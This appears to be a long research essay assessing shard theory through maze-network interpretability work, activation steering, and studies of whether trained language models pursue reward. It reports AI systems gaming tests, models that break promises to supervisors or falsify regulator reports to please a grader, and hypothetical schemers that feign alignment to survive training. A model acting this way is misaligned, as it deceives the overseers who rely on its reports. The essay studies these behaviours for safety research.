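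$$U = \sum_t \gamma^t \left[\frac{1}{1+D(s_t)} + c \cdot \mathbf{1}(s_t = \text{cheese})\right].$$

Here $c$ is the bonus, and the last factor is 1 on the cheese square and 0 elsewhere. A mouse with this goal would most like cheese near the corner, where it could collect both kinds of value at once, and it would also prefer a short walk. This single objective could therefore produce the two effects the team was sure of. It does not include the straight-line distance from the mouse to the cheese, so only Turner's predicted effect would distinguish this objective from shards, and that effect has the weakest support.

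Grietzer and Turner also suspected that the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a maze. In one maze, it was three squares from the cheese but headed for the corner instead. An agent with one fixed utility function shouldn't change its ranking of the cheese and the corner just because it has moved. But statistics about decision squares can't show such a change, because they cover only one choice per maze. A test would compare the network's move probabilities at every square with those implied by the best-fitting fixed goal.

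A reader asked Turner whether a bigger network of this type could learn to search for the best path. He thought the design basically ruled it out, because convolutional networks are bad at representing search. If this network could hardly have become a planner with one fixed goal, its failure to become one is weak evidence about networks that could.

### The cheese vector and channel 55

Turner's team also looked inside the network. About halfway through, the network produces 128 grids, called channels, each with 16×16 activations, for a total of 32,768 numbers. Turner's first idea was to record these numbers at the start of a maze with the cheese in place, record them again with the cheese removed, and subtract the second set from the first. The team called the result the cheese vector. For example, if two activations were (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it, their entries in the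 cheese vector would be (1, 1).

They then subtracted the cheese vector from the network's activations at every step. At the starting square, this trivially produces the activations for a maze without cheese. It need not do so elsewhere in the maze, but the mouse still mostly ignored the cheese there. Using random numbers of a similar size instead made the mouse's behavior incoherent.

Adding the vector did almost nothing, and a vector from one maze usually failed in another. Grietzer guessed that subtracting the vector stopped the network from detecting cheese in one part of the picture. If so, a vector from one maze should work in a different maze with cheese in the same place, and it did. The mouse often, but not always, behaved exactly as if the cheese weren't there.

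While looking through the channels that the cheese vector changed, Grietzer found that channel 55 has positive activations where the cheese is and negative activations elsewhere. Ten other channels also track the cheese's location. Turner had a hunch that moving the positive activations would move the mouse, and tested it before writing down a prediction, so there is no forecast to score for one of the project's most striking results. When the team set a single activation in channel 55 to a large positive value, the mouse often went to the matching place in the maze, most reliably towards the upper right.

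Mini and colleagues measured this control by the average probability, at each step, that the mouse would keep to the direct path to the chosen square. In 13×13 mazes, it was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. At a constant 0.647 per step, a mouse would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1% of the time. Moving the real cheese guided the mouse better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese's location.

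To check what the eleven channels carry, the team replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the swap should not affect the mouse's moves when the other maze has its cheese in the same place, but should affect them a lot when it doesn't. Across 30 mazes, the mouse's move probabilities changed by an average of 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and 1.26% with the cheese elsewhere. For eleven other channels, the changes were 0.60% and 0.54%. The cheese channels did respond to the location of the cheese, but Turner thought the difference was smaller than the hypothesis predicted.

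The average may have hidden the effect, since a few large changes at important squares can disappear among many tiny ones. Both the team and a reader raised this problem in March. The paper instead counts how often the swap changes the mouse's most likely move at the decision square. Across 200 mazes, this happened in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere and in 11% when it was in the same place. This measure is more sensible and its result much clearer, though the team chose it after seeing a disappointing result from the first. The channels also carry something besides the location of the cheese, since the swap sometimes changed the move even when that location was the same.

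### Wanting the cheese, or knowing where it is

Turner and colleagues described the circuits behind channel 55 as pieces of a cheese shard, or "subshards", and as part of the mouse's motivation. A reader asked why the channel wasn't simply the network's belief about where the cheese is. If someone changed your memory of where you left your house keys, you would look for them in a different place but want them just as much.

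The team's main reason was that different channels seem to start different computations, each of which encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. Turner added that by "motivation" he meant whatever part of the network attracts the mouse to a target that moves with the cheese. He argued that any motivation must eventually break down into parts that don't look like motivations, so finding that one part just marks a location will feel strange at first.

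The reader agreed about the breakdown but expected that, in practice, editing the beliefs of a smart agent with complicated plans wouldn't give reliable control over what it does, whereas editing its values might. Turner accepted this and said he was more interested in learning how motivations are built than in controlling an advanced AI this way.

The reader's question matters more for judging shard theory, though Turner is right that a motivation has to be made of something. A mouse with a single fixed goal of reaching cheese would also need to represent where the cheese is, and changing that representation would redirect it just as well. The success with channel 55 therefore barely favors shards over a fixed goal.

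The claim about different conditions would be stronger evidence if it held up. Editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, unlike editing channel 55, but the team didn't understand how to use channel 42 reliably. A better experiment would be to look for an edit that makes the mouse less interested in cheese in one kind of situation, then check whether the rest of the network still represents the cheese's location correctly. If it does, the edit has changed what the mouse pursues without changing what it knows about where the cheese is.

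The team soon reported a result that may be closer to this. Adding a "top-right vector" to the network's activations made the mouse go to the top-right corner, and the same vector also worked in other mazes. A reader speculated that the vector might act on a part of the network that weighs one heuristic against another, which is the kind of part shard theory requires.

In September 2024, a participant in a course run by BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety, used the same network to study whether context activates the cheese shard. The participant placed the mouse at every position in a maze with no inner walls. Cheese strongly affected the mouse's moves when nearby but had little effect when far away. The participant also trained probes, which are simple statistical models, to detect cheese from the network's activations. At every layer tested, probes given enough activations could detect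 whether there was cheese, wherever the mouse was, and at most layers they were perfectly accurate.

So the network registers cheese that it does not act on. This helps with the dispute over belief and motivation, because the mouse's indifference to distant cheese can't come from failing to detect it. The result also fits shard theory's claim about context. However, a mouse that discounts the future would also be less drawn to distant cheese. Without inner walls, cheese that is close in a straight line is nearly always a short walk away, so the project couldn't separate the two distances that Turner had wanted to tell apart. The network had also never trained in an empty maze, and in the middle of one its moves looked arbitrary until the cheese appeared. The project's write-up rightly describes its findings as starting points rather than conclusive evidence.

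### The DreamerV3 bet

One reader of the reanalysis thought shards would turn out to be a feature of weak agents. The reader predicted that as agents become more capable, "it is trying to get the cheese" will become a simpler and more accurate description. Turner disagreed and offered to bet.

The reader proposed training DreamerV3 on the same mazes. DreamerV3 is a reinforcement learning program that learns a world model along with its policy. The reader would bet at even odds that it would get the cheese more than 90% of the time, wherever the cheese was in the maze, and gave a 20% chance that it would succeed more than 99% of the time. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by a figure above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%.

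This could have been a good test, since it had a public measure, stated thresholds and two people who expected different results. But in that discussion they never agreed on terms, and neither reported running the experiment. Turner also said that the result wouldn't much strengthen or weaken shard theory for language models. If so, he would have learned something about DreamerV3 from losing the bet, but little about the version of the theory he cared about most. Anyone making such a bet should first agree on how much the result would change each side's view. Whether we can learn much about advanced AI from small networks is a separate question.

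Existing data could settle part of the disagreement. Langosco and colleagues had also trained networks with the cheese spread over larger regions. The reader predicted that a network trained with a 15×15 region would get the cheese more than 95% of the time. Turner replied "Nice prediction!" and included the chart from the original research, though he had found a few videos in which the mouse controlled by that network didn't go to the cheese. The reader also suggested scattering the cheese over 25 random squares during training, and Turner thought this had a good chance of producing something closer to a "global" cheese shard.

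Turner's answer is reasonable, since the reward would then have come from all over the maze. But a mouse with a global shard would behave much as if it had a fixed goal, so shard theory can accommodate both the mouse that often ignores cheese and the mouse that nearly always finds it. For both to count as successful predictions, the theory's proponents would have to specify in advance how widely the cheese must be spread before the mouse stops being drawn to the corner.

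### The missing review

At the end of the questionnaire, the team promised to post its own answers in a retrospective. It repeated the promise in its March results and said that shard theory reasoning had predicted the effect of straight-line distance. When a reader couldn't see how the project was connected to the theory, Turner answered that a careful judgment of how much the theory had helped would depend on looking at his preregistered predictions.

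That review doesn't seem to have appeared. By August 2026, the list of posts linking to the March results had dozens of entries but no retrospective, and the copy of the questionnaire on Turner's website leaves out the promise. The team did publish its data and code, and it reported several failures. But without the private forecasts, nobody outside the team can work out how many of them came true, or how many predictions Turner made besides the one that was confirmed.

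The team published dated forecasts for one idea. After the cheese vector worked, Turner guessed that similar vectors could change other systems without retraining. He gave a 60% chance that the method could quickly remove or modify values in a language model. He lowered this to 35% on 4 March, because several other vectors had failed on the mouse, and raised it to 65% five days later after new results. If we count the forecast as true, the Brier score is 0.32 for the 60% forecast, 0.85 for 35% and 0.25 for 65%, while a 50% forecast would score 0.50. A forecaster who revises a number should therefore say beforehand which version will be scored.

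### Does the success of steering support the theory?

Researchers now call this method activation steering. Turner's team soon used it on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In 2024, Anthropic released a temporary version of its chatbot Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had amplified the activations for that concept. Turner returned to the maze discussion to claim credit for foreseeing this. He said that after seeing the technique work on only a few mazes, he had put 60% on it being a big deal for language models.

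He deserves a good deal of that credit, but the team's published forecast was narrower. The team predicted that the method could modify a language model's values, and added that whether it would work well, deeply or reliably was "another question entirely".

It's less clear that shard theory deserves the credit. Turner says that he would not have tried the project or its edits without it, and he is in the best position to know. But according to Turner and colleagues, earlier work on a "truth vector" in language models inspired the cheese vector, and other researchers had already used vectors to change the style of a model's sentences. Jacob Hilton and colleagues had also used small edits to blind an agent to particular objects in another video game, although they found the edits with an optimization procedure. People could therefore arrive at similar methods without believing in shards.

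A false theory can also lead someone to a useful experiment. Successful steering is evidence for shard theory only if steering is more likely to work when the theory is true than when it is false. Steering requires a network to represent something, such as cheese or a bridge, in a way that a simple addition can change. A network with one fixed goal could represent things that way too. Roger's question about what shard theory predicts beyond "it's a neural network" also applies here.

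Steering doesn't identify where a value is located, either. Another project that Turner supervised, *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024), found hundreds of vectors that each made a language model write code when added to its activations. The vectors are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), so none is a near-copy of another. If each vector counted as the discovery of a shard, this model would have more than 800 shards for writing code.

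Steering could still test the theory if researchers made the prediction from an agent's training history. They would look at when the agent had received rewards, then write down where a particular vector should strongly affect its behavior and where it should have little effect, before trying the vector. Turner's team found the cheese vector by trying its first idea, and worked out afterwards where it applied.

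## How to test whether trained models pursue reward

According to shard theory, and contrary to several rival accounts, training an AI system with reward doesn't usually produce a system that pursues reward. Researchers have published much more evidence on this dispute since 2025, but how strong that evidence is depends on which version of the claim they are testing.

### Three versions of the claim

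*Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. Suppose a trainer rewards a cleaning robot by pressing a button. If the robot is a reward optimizer, it would rather have the button pressed in a dirty room than clean the room and get no press. Turner claimed that deep reinforcement learning agents "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". In 2023 he added that the essay was about policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes REINFORCE.

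The weakest reading of shard theory's claim about reward is that trained agents need not pursue it. A single agent that doesn't pursue reward proves this, and the maze network is an example because it often moved past the cheese. The strongest reading is that trained agents almost never pursue reward, so a handful of ordinary training runs that produced reward optimizers would refute it.

Turner's wording is closest to a reading between these two, that trained agents usually don't pursue reward as their main aim. This claim is hard to refute. If researchers tested 20 models and found that 8 put reward first, many people would be alarmed, but the claim would still be true. It could also be true if all 20 cared about reward to some extent, because Turner expects intelligent agents to have weaker, secondary values around reward. To test this reading, researchers first have to specify which models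 count and how strong a preference for reward makes it the main aim.

### Does training select for reward-seeking?

Chan's 2022 critique gave the main argument against Turner's claim. Reinforcement learning favors systems that score higher, but a system trained on a few tasks can score well by pursuing something that merely accompanies reward, as the mouse did with the top-right corner. As developers add more kinds of tasks, fewer of these substitutes work on all of them. Chan therefore expected training to eliminate the imperfect substitutes and favor strategies that aim at reward directly.

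Suppose there are 1,000 possible substitutes for reward, and each one independently matches reward in 80% of task types. After 10 types, about $1000 \times 0.8^{10} = 107$ of them still have a perfect record. After 50 types, the expected number is 0.014, so reward itself is probably the only candidate that has matched every time.

But this calculation assumes that an agent relies on the same substitute everywhere. An agent with a separate shard for each type of task could earn full reward by relying on 50 different substitutes. In his essay, Turner granted that if an agent trains on a broad curriculum, such as one with both mazes and sonnets, all the tasks may strengthen thoughts about reward, while each task strengthens only its own specialized skills. But he thought training would select just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities.

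He illustrated this with an agent that gets reward only when it reaches a goal, which is the only red object. Training then selects for reaching the goal, and for reaching red objects, exactly as much as for getting reward. Training with goals in other colors would rule out the preference for red but not the preference for reaching goals. Chan's argument is therefore strongest when a high score is the only thing the training tasks have in common.

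Turner also replied that training acts only on what an agent tries, so a reward it never receives changes nothing. He imagined a glitch that would give AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, a million points for a specific sequence of 300 moves. Even if the program had a 90% chance of making each move correctly, its chance of completing the sequence would be $0.9^{300}$, or about 2 in 100 trillion. In a billion games, its chance of finding the glitch even once would be about 1 in 50,000. He compared selection arguments that ignore this problem to a gunsmith's argument that wolves will evolve sniper rifles because wolves with rifles would have more offspring.

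The glitch shows that training doesn't necessarily produce a system that gets the most reward possible. It is weaker evidence against Chan's conclusion, because an agent can pursue reward and still miss a source of it that is nearly impossible to find.

The reply is even weaker for language models, because they learn about graders and exploits from training text before they receive their first reward, and so can find an exploit by reasoning rather than by chance. Turner later withdrew a related argument, that reward-seeking would have to form early in reinforcement learning, before a system knew what reward was. He now accepts that reinforcement could strengthen shards that seek reward, because language models already have the concept of reward. He also suspects that models may learn the stereotype that smart AIs want reward and then act it out.

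Byrnes objected to Chan that developers don't want systems that exploit their rewards, and will redesign the training when they see it happen. Chan answered that the developers would then be selecting for whatever second measure they used to check the system, so in effect they would be training it on the sum of the reward and that measure. Turner considered selecting on a measure very different from training on it, because the second measure doesn't send any gradient into the network. Choosing the best of 16 finished runs, for instance, provides at most four bits of selection. This is a good reason to doubt that a final check shapes a model's values much, although developers who repeat the cycle many times will select more strongly.

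### What Turner's own probabilities leave at risk

In the exchange under Chan's critique, Turner estimated a roughly 2–5% chance that agents end up basing their decisions mainly on something very close to reward, such as the stored reward number. He estimated about a 60% chance that they care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake, as he thinks people do. He said he was confused about the human case and could easily change his mind.

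If Turner's 2–5% for agents that put reward first is part of his larger figure for agents that care about reward, he gave 55–58% to agents that care about reward but put something else first, and about 40% to agents that don't care about it at all. An experiment in which a model sometimes follows the score for its own sake would therefore confirm what he already thought more likely than not. Only the 2–5% estimate conflicts sharply with Chan's argument, and testing it requires a way to measure whether a model puts reward first.

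Turner has since published a forecast, with conditions for settling it, that reinforcement learning will not "spontaneously" turn a system into a reward optimizer. He would be wrong if a published result showed a system that, when forced to choose between getting more reward and completing the task, chose reward in more than 70% of cases across diverse tasks. The behavior would have to come from standard training, not from instructions or demonstrations. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

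This forecast is much better than one without a threshold, but its last condition isn't part of the 2022 definition. A system that always did whatever scored best but never interfered with the scoring would be a reward optimizer under that definition, but it wouldn't prove the forecast wrong.

### Why cheating on a test isn't enough

Researchers usually use "reward hacking" to mean getting a high score in a way the system's developers didn't intend. For example, a model might write the expected answers into a program instead of making the program compute them.

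When the nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 with its standard agent software, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that this estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is outside the range where METR trusts its test. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation because METR had received sensitive information.

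GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests, but this is only very weak evidence for or against the hypothesis that it was pursuing reward. Suppose a model was rewarded during training whenever its code passed a set of tests. Credit assignment would strengthen whatever made the tests pass, including tricks such as searching for the hidden tests. The model would then cheat on similar tests even if no part of the network represented reward. A reward-seeker would also cheat, because passing the tests raises its score.

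Turner has explained reward hacking this way. Commenting on OpenAI's research as TurnTrout, he agreed that the results "kinda" showed a model optimizing for reward, but said its target was something like passing the tests. In a later essay, he distinguished "specification gaming" (finding unintended ways to complete a task) from "reward optimization" (trying to raise the reward for its own sake). He said that what people had observed until then was basically pure specification gaming.

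As evidence, Turner cited work by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, who tried to lead Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This counts against a strong drive to tamper with reward. It is weaker evidence about whether a model would raise its score by choosing whatever answer the grader prefers, and Turner agreed that there was no experimental data on that kind of reward optimization.

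His distinction matters for predicting behavior, because a model with a habit of passing tests and a model that seeks reward will act differently once passing the tests stops earning reward. Some readers thought it made little practical difference, since few systems get the chance to overwrite their own reward. Some cases are also hard to classify. One reader asked about an AI that was told to make a program faster and instead changed the timer to report zero. Another answered that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, not part of it.

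In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model that had learned to exploit flawed rewards in production-style training. Learning to cheat also made the model misbehave in other situations. But Mallen and Shlegeris write in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) that the model cared about reward hacking when it was coding and behaved as intended in ordinary chat. Shard theory can explain this difference as a cheating shard that is active only during coding. An account in which the model seeks reward only where it expects a grader can explain it too.

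Models sometimes write about graders while working through a problem, but this is also hard to interpret. Turner pointed out that a model may write "to get higher reward" loosely to mean "to do well", or because it has read that AIs talk like this. It may also want the reward as a means to something else. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in one incident seemed to be driven mainly by interest in how their scorer worked. They may have been interested because they wanted a high score, or the interest may have been another habit that had helped them pass tests.

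### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A better test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behavior changes too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

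The researchers start with two copies of a model. They train one on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They train the other on documents with these preferences reversed. Both sets of documents describe only what the grader and users prefer, and never show an AI acting on those preferences. The researchers then have both copies write code and measure how often each uses a given style.

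Let $p$ be how often one copy uses a style after reading that the grader prefers it, and $q$ how often the other copy uses the same style after reading that the grader prefers the alternative. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by the difference

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The two parties' preferences must conflict because, when the documents described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that everyone else shared it. A model could then adopt the grader's style to please users.

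To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame weak training, since the original model already favored the grader. They may be right, but this was the only case where the method had to overcome such a bias, and it didn't fully succeed.

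They then tested four checkpoints (saved copies) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned models from each checkpoint, covering three coding styles, all six pairings of four parties, and both directions of each preference. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints sided with the grader more as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at learning from documents.

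In the most striking test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward task completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

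In each case, OpenAI's leadership was said to want the opposite of what the grader rewarded. A similar pattern showed up in a second test, in which a model could falsify reports to regulators.

A simple habit of completing tasks can't explain these results, because the late checkpoint would then have broken its promise about equally often under both beliefs. A habit of passing tests also doesn't easily explain the coding styles, since a program works equally well with single or double quotation marks. At least in these tasks, the late checkpoint's behavior depended on what it believed the grader would reward.

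Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks with flawed tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. The trained gpt-oss-120b responded far more than the original to the grader's preference between two ways of building a list, with an average shift of 86 percentage points, up from 33. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so at least one of these models seems to have learned something broader than that.

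These findings count against the claim that trained models almost never seek reward, but less strongly against Turner's actual claim, which was about valuing reward for its own sake. The definition used by Højmark and colleagues also covers a model that pleases its grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. The o3 checkpoints also didn't try to change the reward signal, so the result doesn't settle Turner's forecast. But when the grader was said to reward honesty, the late checkpoint sacrificed its task to keep its promise in 91% of runs, which is close to the choice in Turner's 2022 definition.

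The researchers list several reasons for caution. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short programming problems. They had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model might only reflect a poor setup. Reading about honesty may also have made the models more honest in general, since the early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before under both beliefs.

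### Separating a habit from the pursuit of reward

A more decisive experiment would combine the arbitrary preferences used in the coding tests with the real sacrifice required in the promise test. During training, a high score usually comes with familiar signs of success, such as passed tests, a finished task and a satisfied user. The experiment would separate the score from all of these signs at once.

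Researchers could use documents to teach a model trained on coding tasks that the grader now gives full marks to any program with exactly seven comments and ignores everything else. They would then set a task that needs more than seven comments because the user wants one on every function, and include a test that checks for them. The model could satisfy the grader or the test, but not both. To show whether the model follows the test or the user's intent, some versions would also include a faulty test that passes only if the program gives a wrong answer.

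| Situation | Reward-seeking | Habit of passing tests | Following the user's intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score depends on a correct test, as in training. | Passes the test | Passes the test | Passes the test |
| The score depends on a faulty test. | Gives the wrong answer | Gives the wrong answer | Gives the right answer |
| The score depends only on having seven comments, and the test is correct. | Writes seven comments and fails the test | Passes the test | Passes the test |
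| The score depends only on having seven comments, and the test is faulty. | Writes seven comments and fails the test | Gives the wrong answer and passes | Gives the right answer with full comments |

Only the last situation separates all three hypotheses. The model must not receive any reward during the experiment, because a few rewarded attempts could teach a test-passing model to write seven comments. For the same reason, its first attempts are the most informative. A reward-seeker should change its behavior as soon as it believes the rule has changed, while a habit should change only after new reinforcement.

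Stating the new rule in the prompt would be simpler, but the model might treat it as an instruction or notice that it was being tested. Højmark and colleagues found a model that chose what users preferred because it expected graders to reward that choice. A researcher who looked only at the code would have counted this as loyalty to users. Some copies of the model should read that an unimportant authority, rather than the grader, wants seven comments, to check that the documents themselves aren't causing the effect.

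Suppose that reward-seeking gives a 90% chance that the model mostly writes seven comments in the last situation, and a habit of passing tests gives a 10% chance. If it does, the odds in favor of reward-seeking rise by a factor of 9. If it passes the faulty test instead, they fall by up to the same factor. (The numbers are invented, and researchers should agree on their own before they run the experiment.)

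For shard theory, it matters where the model follows the score as well as whether it does. Turner now allows that training can produce a shard that seeks reward. Such a shard should be strongest in situations similar to those where reinforcement strengthened thoughts about graders. A model trained mainly on coding might therefore follow the score when coding and ignore it when giving gardening advice. A model with reward as its single fixed goal should follow the score in both, as long as it believes both are scored. If the model follows the score everywhere, proponents could still say that it has one very broad shard, unless they have ruled this out beforehand.

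### Other motives that earn the same reward

Mallen and Shlegeris treat reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could select. They argue that training strengthens a motivation when the behavior it causes gives it more influence over the model's future actions. In their simple model, three kinds of motivation can gain influence equally well. A reward-seeker wants the score itself. A schemer earns a high score because it wants something, such as long-term power, that it can get only if it survives training. The third kind, which is the closest to shard theory, is a mixture of narrower motives, each active in some situations, that together produce the highest-scoring behavior.

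If all three behave identically throughout training, their behavior gives a Bayes factor of 1 between any two of them, and choosing between them depends on other considerations. Mallen and Shlegeris think a single general motive might be favored because it takes fewer parameters to represent, while a mixture might be favored because narrow rules are faster to apply. They expect a mixture to do badly on new tasks that none of its narrow motives fit, which resembles Chan's argument. But they note that developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one motive for each could be enough.

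A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that this approach leaves out how an AI's motives might change as it reflects on them. The approach also assumes that training finds the high-scoring behavior. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that a model penalized early for one clumsy exploit may never try a subtler version that would have scored well. This is Turner's point about exploration, and the more it applies to real training, the less anyone can predict a model's motives from what would have scored best.

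A reader of the original essay suggested rewarding models for arbitrary or harmful behavior to see which ones would do it, and guessed that the late o3 checkpoint would be much more likely to do it than other models. Højmark and colleagues' results fit that guess, at least when the late checkpoint is compared with the early one.

Mallen and Shlegeris discuss a similar "honest test", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows the developers will then retrain it. A schemer that wants to be deployed and a model with the values its developers intended should both refuse. If developers retrain their models until they refuse, they will remove the open reward-seekers but may keep the schemers. To learn what reinforcement produces, researchers should therefore test checkpoints from before this retraining,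 as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

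## How to test whether a language model's values depend on context and training history

In the comments under Peli Grietzer's reanalysis of the maze data, the reader who proposed the DreamerV3 test said that a "consequentialist" description would predict AI systems better than shards do by the time they reach human-level ability, or even sooner. Turner replied in 2023 that modeling even GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as having shards predicts it well, while the consequentialist view doesn't, and he offered to bet. The discussion then went back to mazes, and nobody set terms for a bet on GPT-4.

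Turner used "consequentialist" to mean an agent that searches for whatever best serves a fixed goal. Thinking about consequences didn't make an agent consequentialist in his sense, because he believes that agents made of shards can do that too. He added in a footnote that he sometimes doesn't know what people mean by "utility-theoretic", and that he would consider the predictions of any specific version, but nobody gave him one. The two sides also had no list of situations to test and no scoring rule, so each could have kept citing whichever GPT-4 conversations supported its view.

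### Terms that could settle the bet

The bet first needs a rival model that makes exact predictions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, built a suitable one. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer, and swapped the order to cancel any preference for a letter. They then fitted a formula for the probability $P$ that a model picks $x$ over $y$:

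$$P = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu(x)-\mu(y), \qquad s^2 = \sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y).$$

Here $\mu$ is an outcome's average utility, $\sigma^2$ is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and $\Phi$ turns the ratio $d/s$ into a probability. That probability is 0.5 when the averages are equal. For the bet, the fixed-goal side would have to use the same $\mu$ in every situation.

The claim that a model has a single objective rules out some behavior only if there is a limit on what the objective can depend on. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reviews a proof that rewards which depend only on the agent's latest situation can't express every standard of good behavior. Suppose an assistant must write two letters, either both in French or both in German. Separate rewards for each letter can't capture this, because the second reward would have to favor whichever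 language the first letter used, and it can't depend on the first letter.

The shard side needs a limit too. One option is to let the utilities shift with the context $c$, but only through a few shards:

$$\mu_c(x) = \mu(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{3} s_k(c)\, v_k(x).$$

Here $s_k(c)$ is how closely the context $c$ resembles the $k$th kind of training situation, and $v_k(x)$ is how strongly the shard from that training favors $x$. The bettors would measure $s_k$ from the network's activations before they saw any choices. They would need to know how the model was trained, so a model with published training data would suit the bet better than GPT-4.

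*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) had language models choose between 50 outcomes in five contexts: a bare question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script. The bettors could fit both models to these five contexts, then predict choices in ten new ones, such as a legal memo or a coding agent's notes. A model with a separate shard for every context can fit the first five perfectly but can't predict anything about the other ten.

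Some of the new contexts should require the model to act, because its stated preferences may not affect its behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) argues that researchers should test for this effect rather than assume it.

A standard score for such predictions is the average of $\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that a forecast gave to the choice the model actually made. Suppose the shard forecast typically gives that choice 0.72 and the fixed-goal forecast gives it 0.70. Their scores would differ by only 0.028 per choice, but over 1,000 independent choices that would give a Bayes factor of more than a trillion. But many choices involve the same outcomes in the same context, so they aren't independent, and it would be safer to count contexts. Turner could win the bet if the shard forecast scores higher in at least eight of the ten contexts, which would happen about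 5% of the time if each context were a coin toss. The reader could win if the fixed-goal forecast does, and otherwise nobody would pay.

The bettors should also test a third forecast. A chatbot may choose differently in a Reddit post only because it was trained on a lot of Reddit text. To check this, the bettors could put the same questions to an earlier version of the model, trained only to predict text, and use its choices as the forecast. If these predict the finished model's choices in each context as well as the shard forecast does, reinforcement isn't needed to explain them.

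### Coherence within one context

The best evidence for unified values comes from Mazeika and colleagues' results on 23 models. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced cycles in less than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately as models got larger. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

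Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have value systems and increasingly use them to make decisions. But nearly all of their data come from one kind of question, asked outside any task. Shard theory allows a consistent ranking under those conditions, because the same shards would be active throughout. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that the models it covers rarely contradicted themselves about money and risk, but it similarly treats this consistency as separate from whether irrelevant features of the question affect their choices.

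One of Mazeika and colleagues' findings fits badly with a fixed goal. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum later, and found that GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which a sum $A$ after $t$ months is worth $A/(1+kt)$. If $k$ is 0.2, $1,100 next month is worth $917 today, so the agent takes $1,000 now. But it prefers $1,100 in 13 months (worth $306) to $1,000 in 12 months (worth $294). A year later, it would switch to preferring the $1,000. The curve fitted larger models better. However, people discount the future in the same way, so the models may have copied the pattern from human writing, and nobody tested whether a model would switch after a year.

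Shard theory doesn't definitely predict whether models' values become more unified as models get larger and train for longer. They should if shards that plan take control, as in Chan's list of claims, but they should stay divided if bargaining between shards takes too much computation, as Pope now thinks. A proponent could therefore have accepted *Utility Engineering* whether it found that values became more unified or stayed divided.

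### What changes with the context

Trhlik and colleagues tested whether models' preferences change with context, using five models and over 1.2 million choices. The broad order of outcomes was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, where 1 means an identical ranking. The models preferred saving a life to receiving money, and receiving money to debt. But on average, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in vlogs and for none in the other three contexts.

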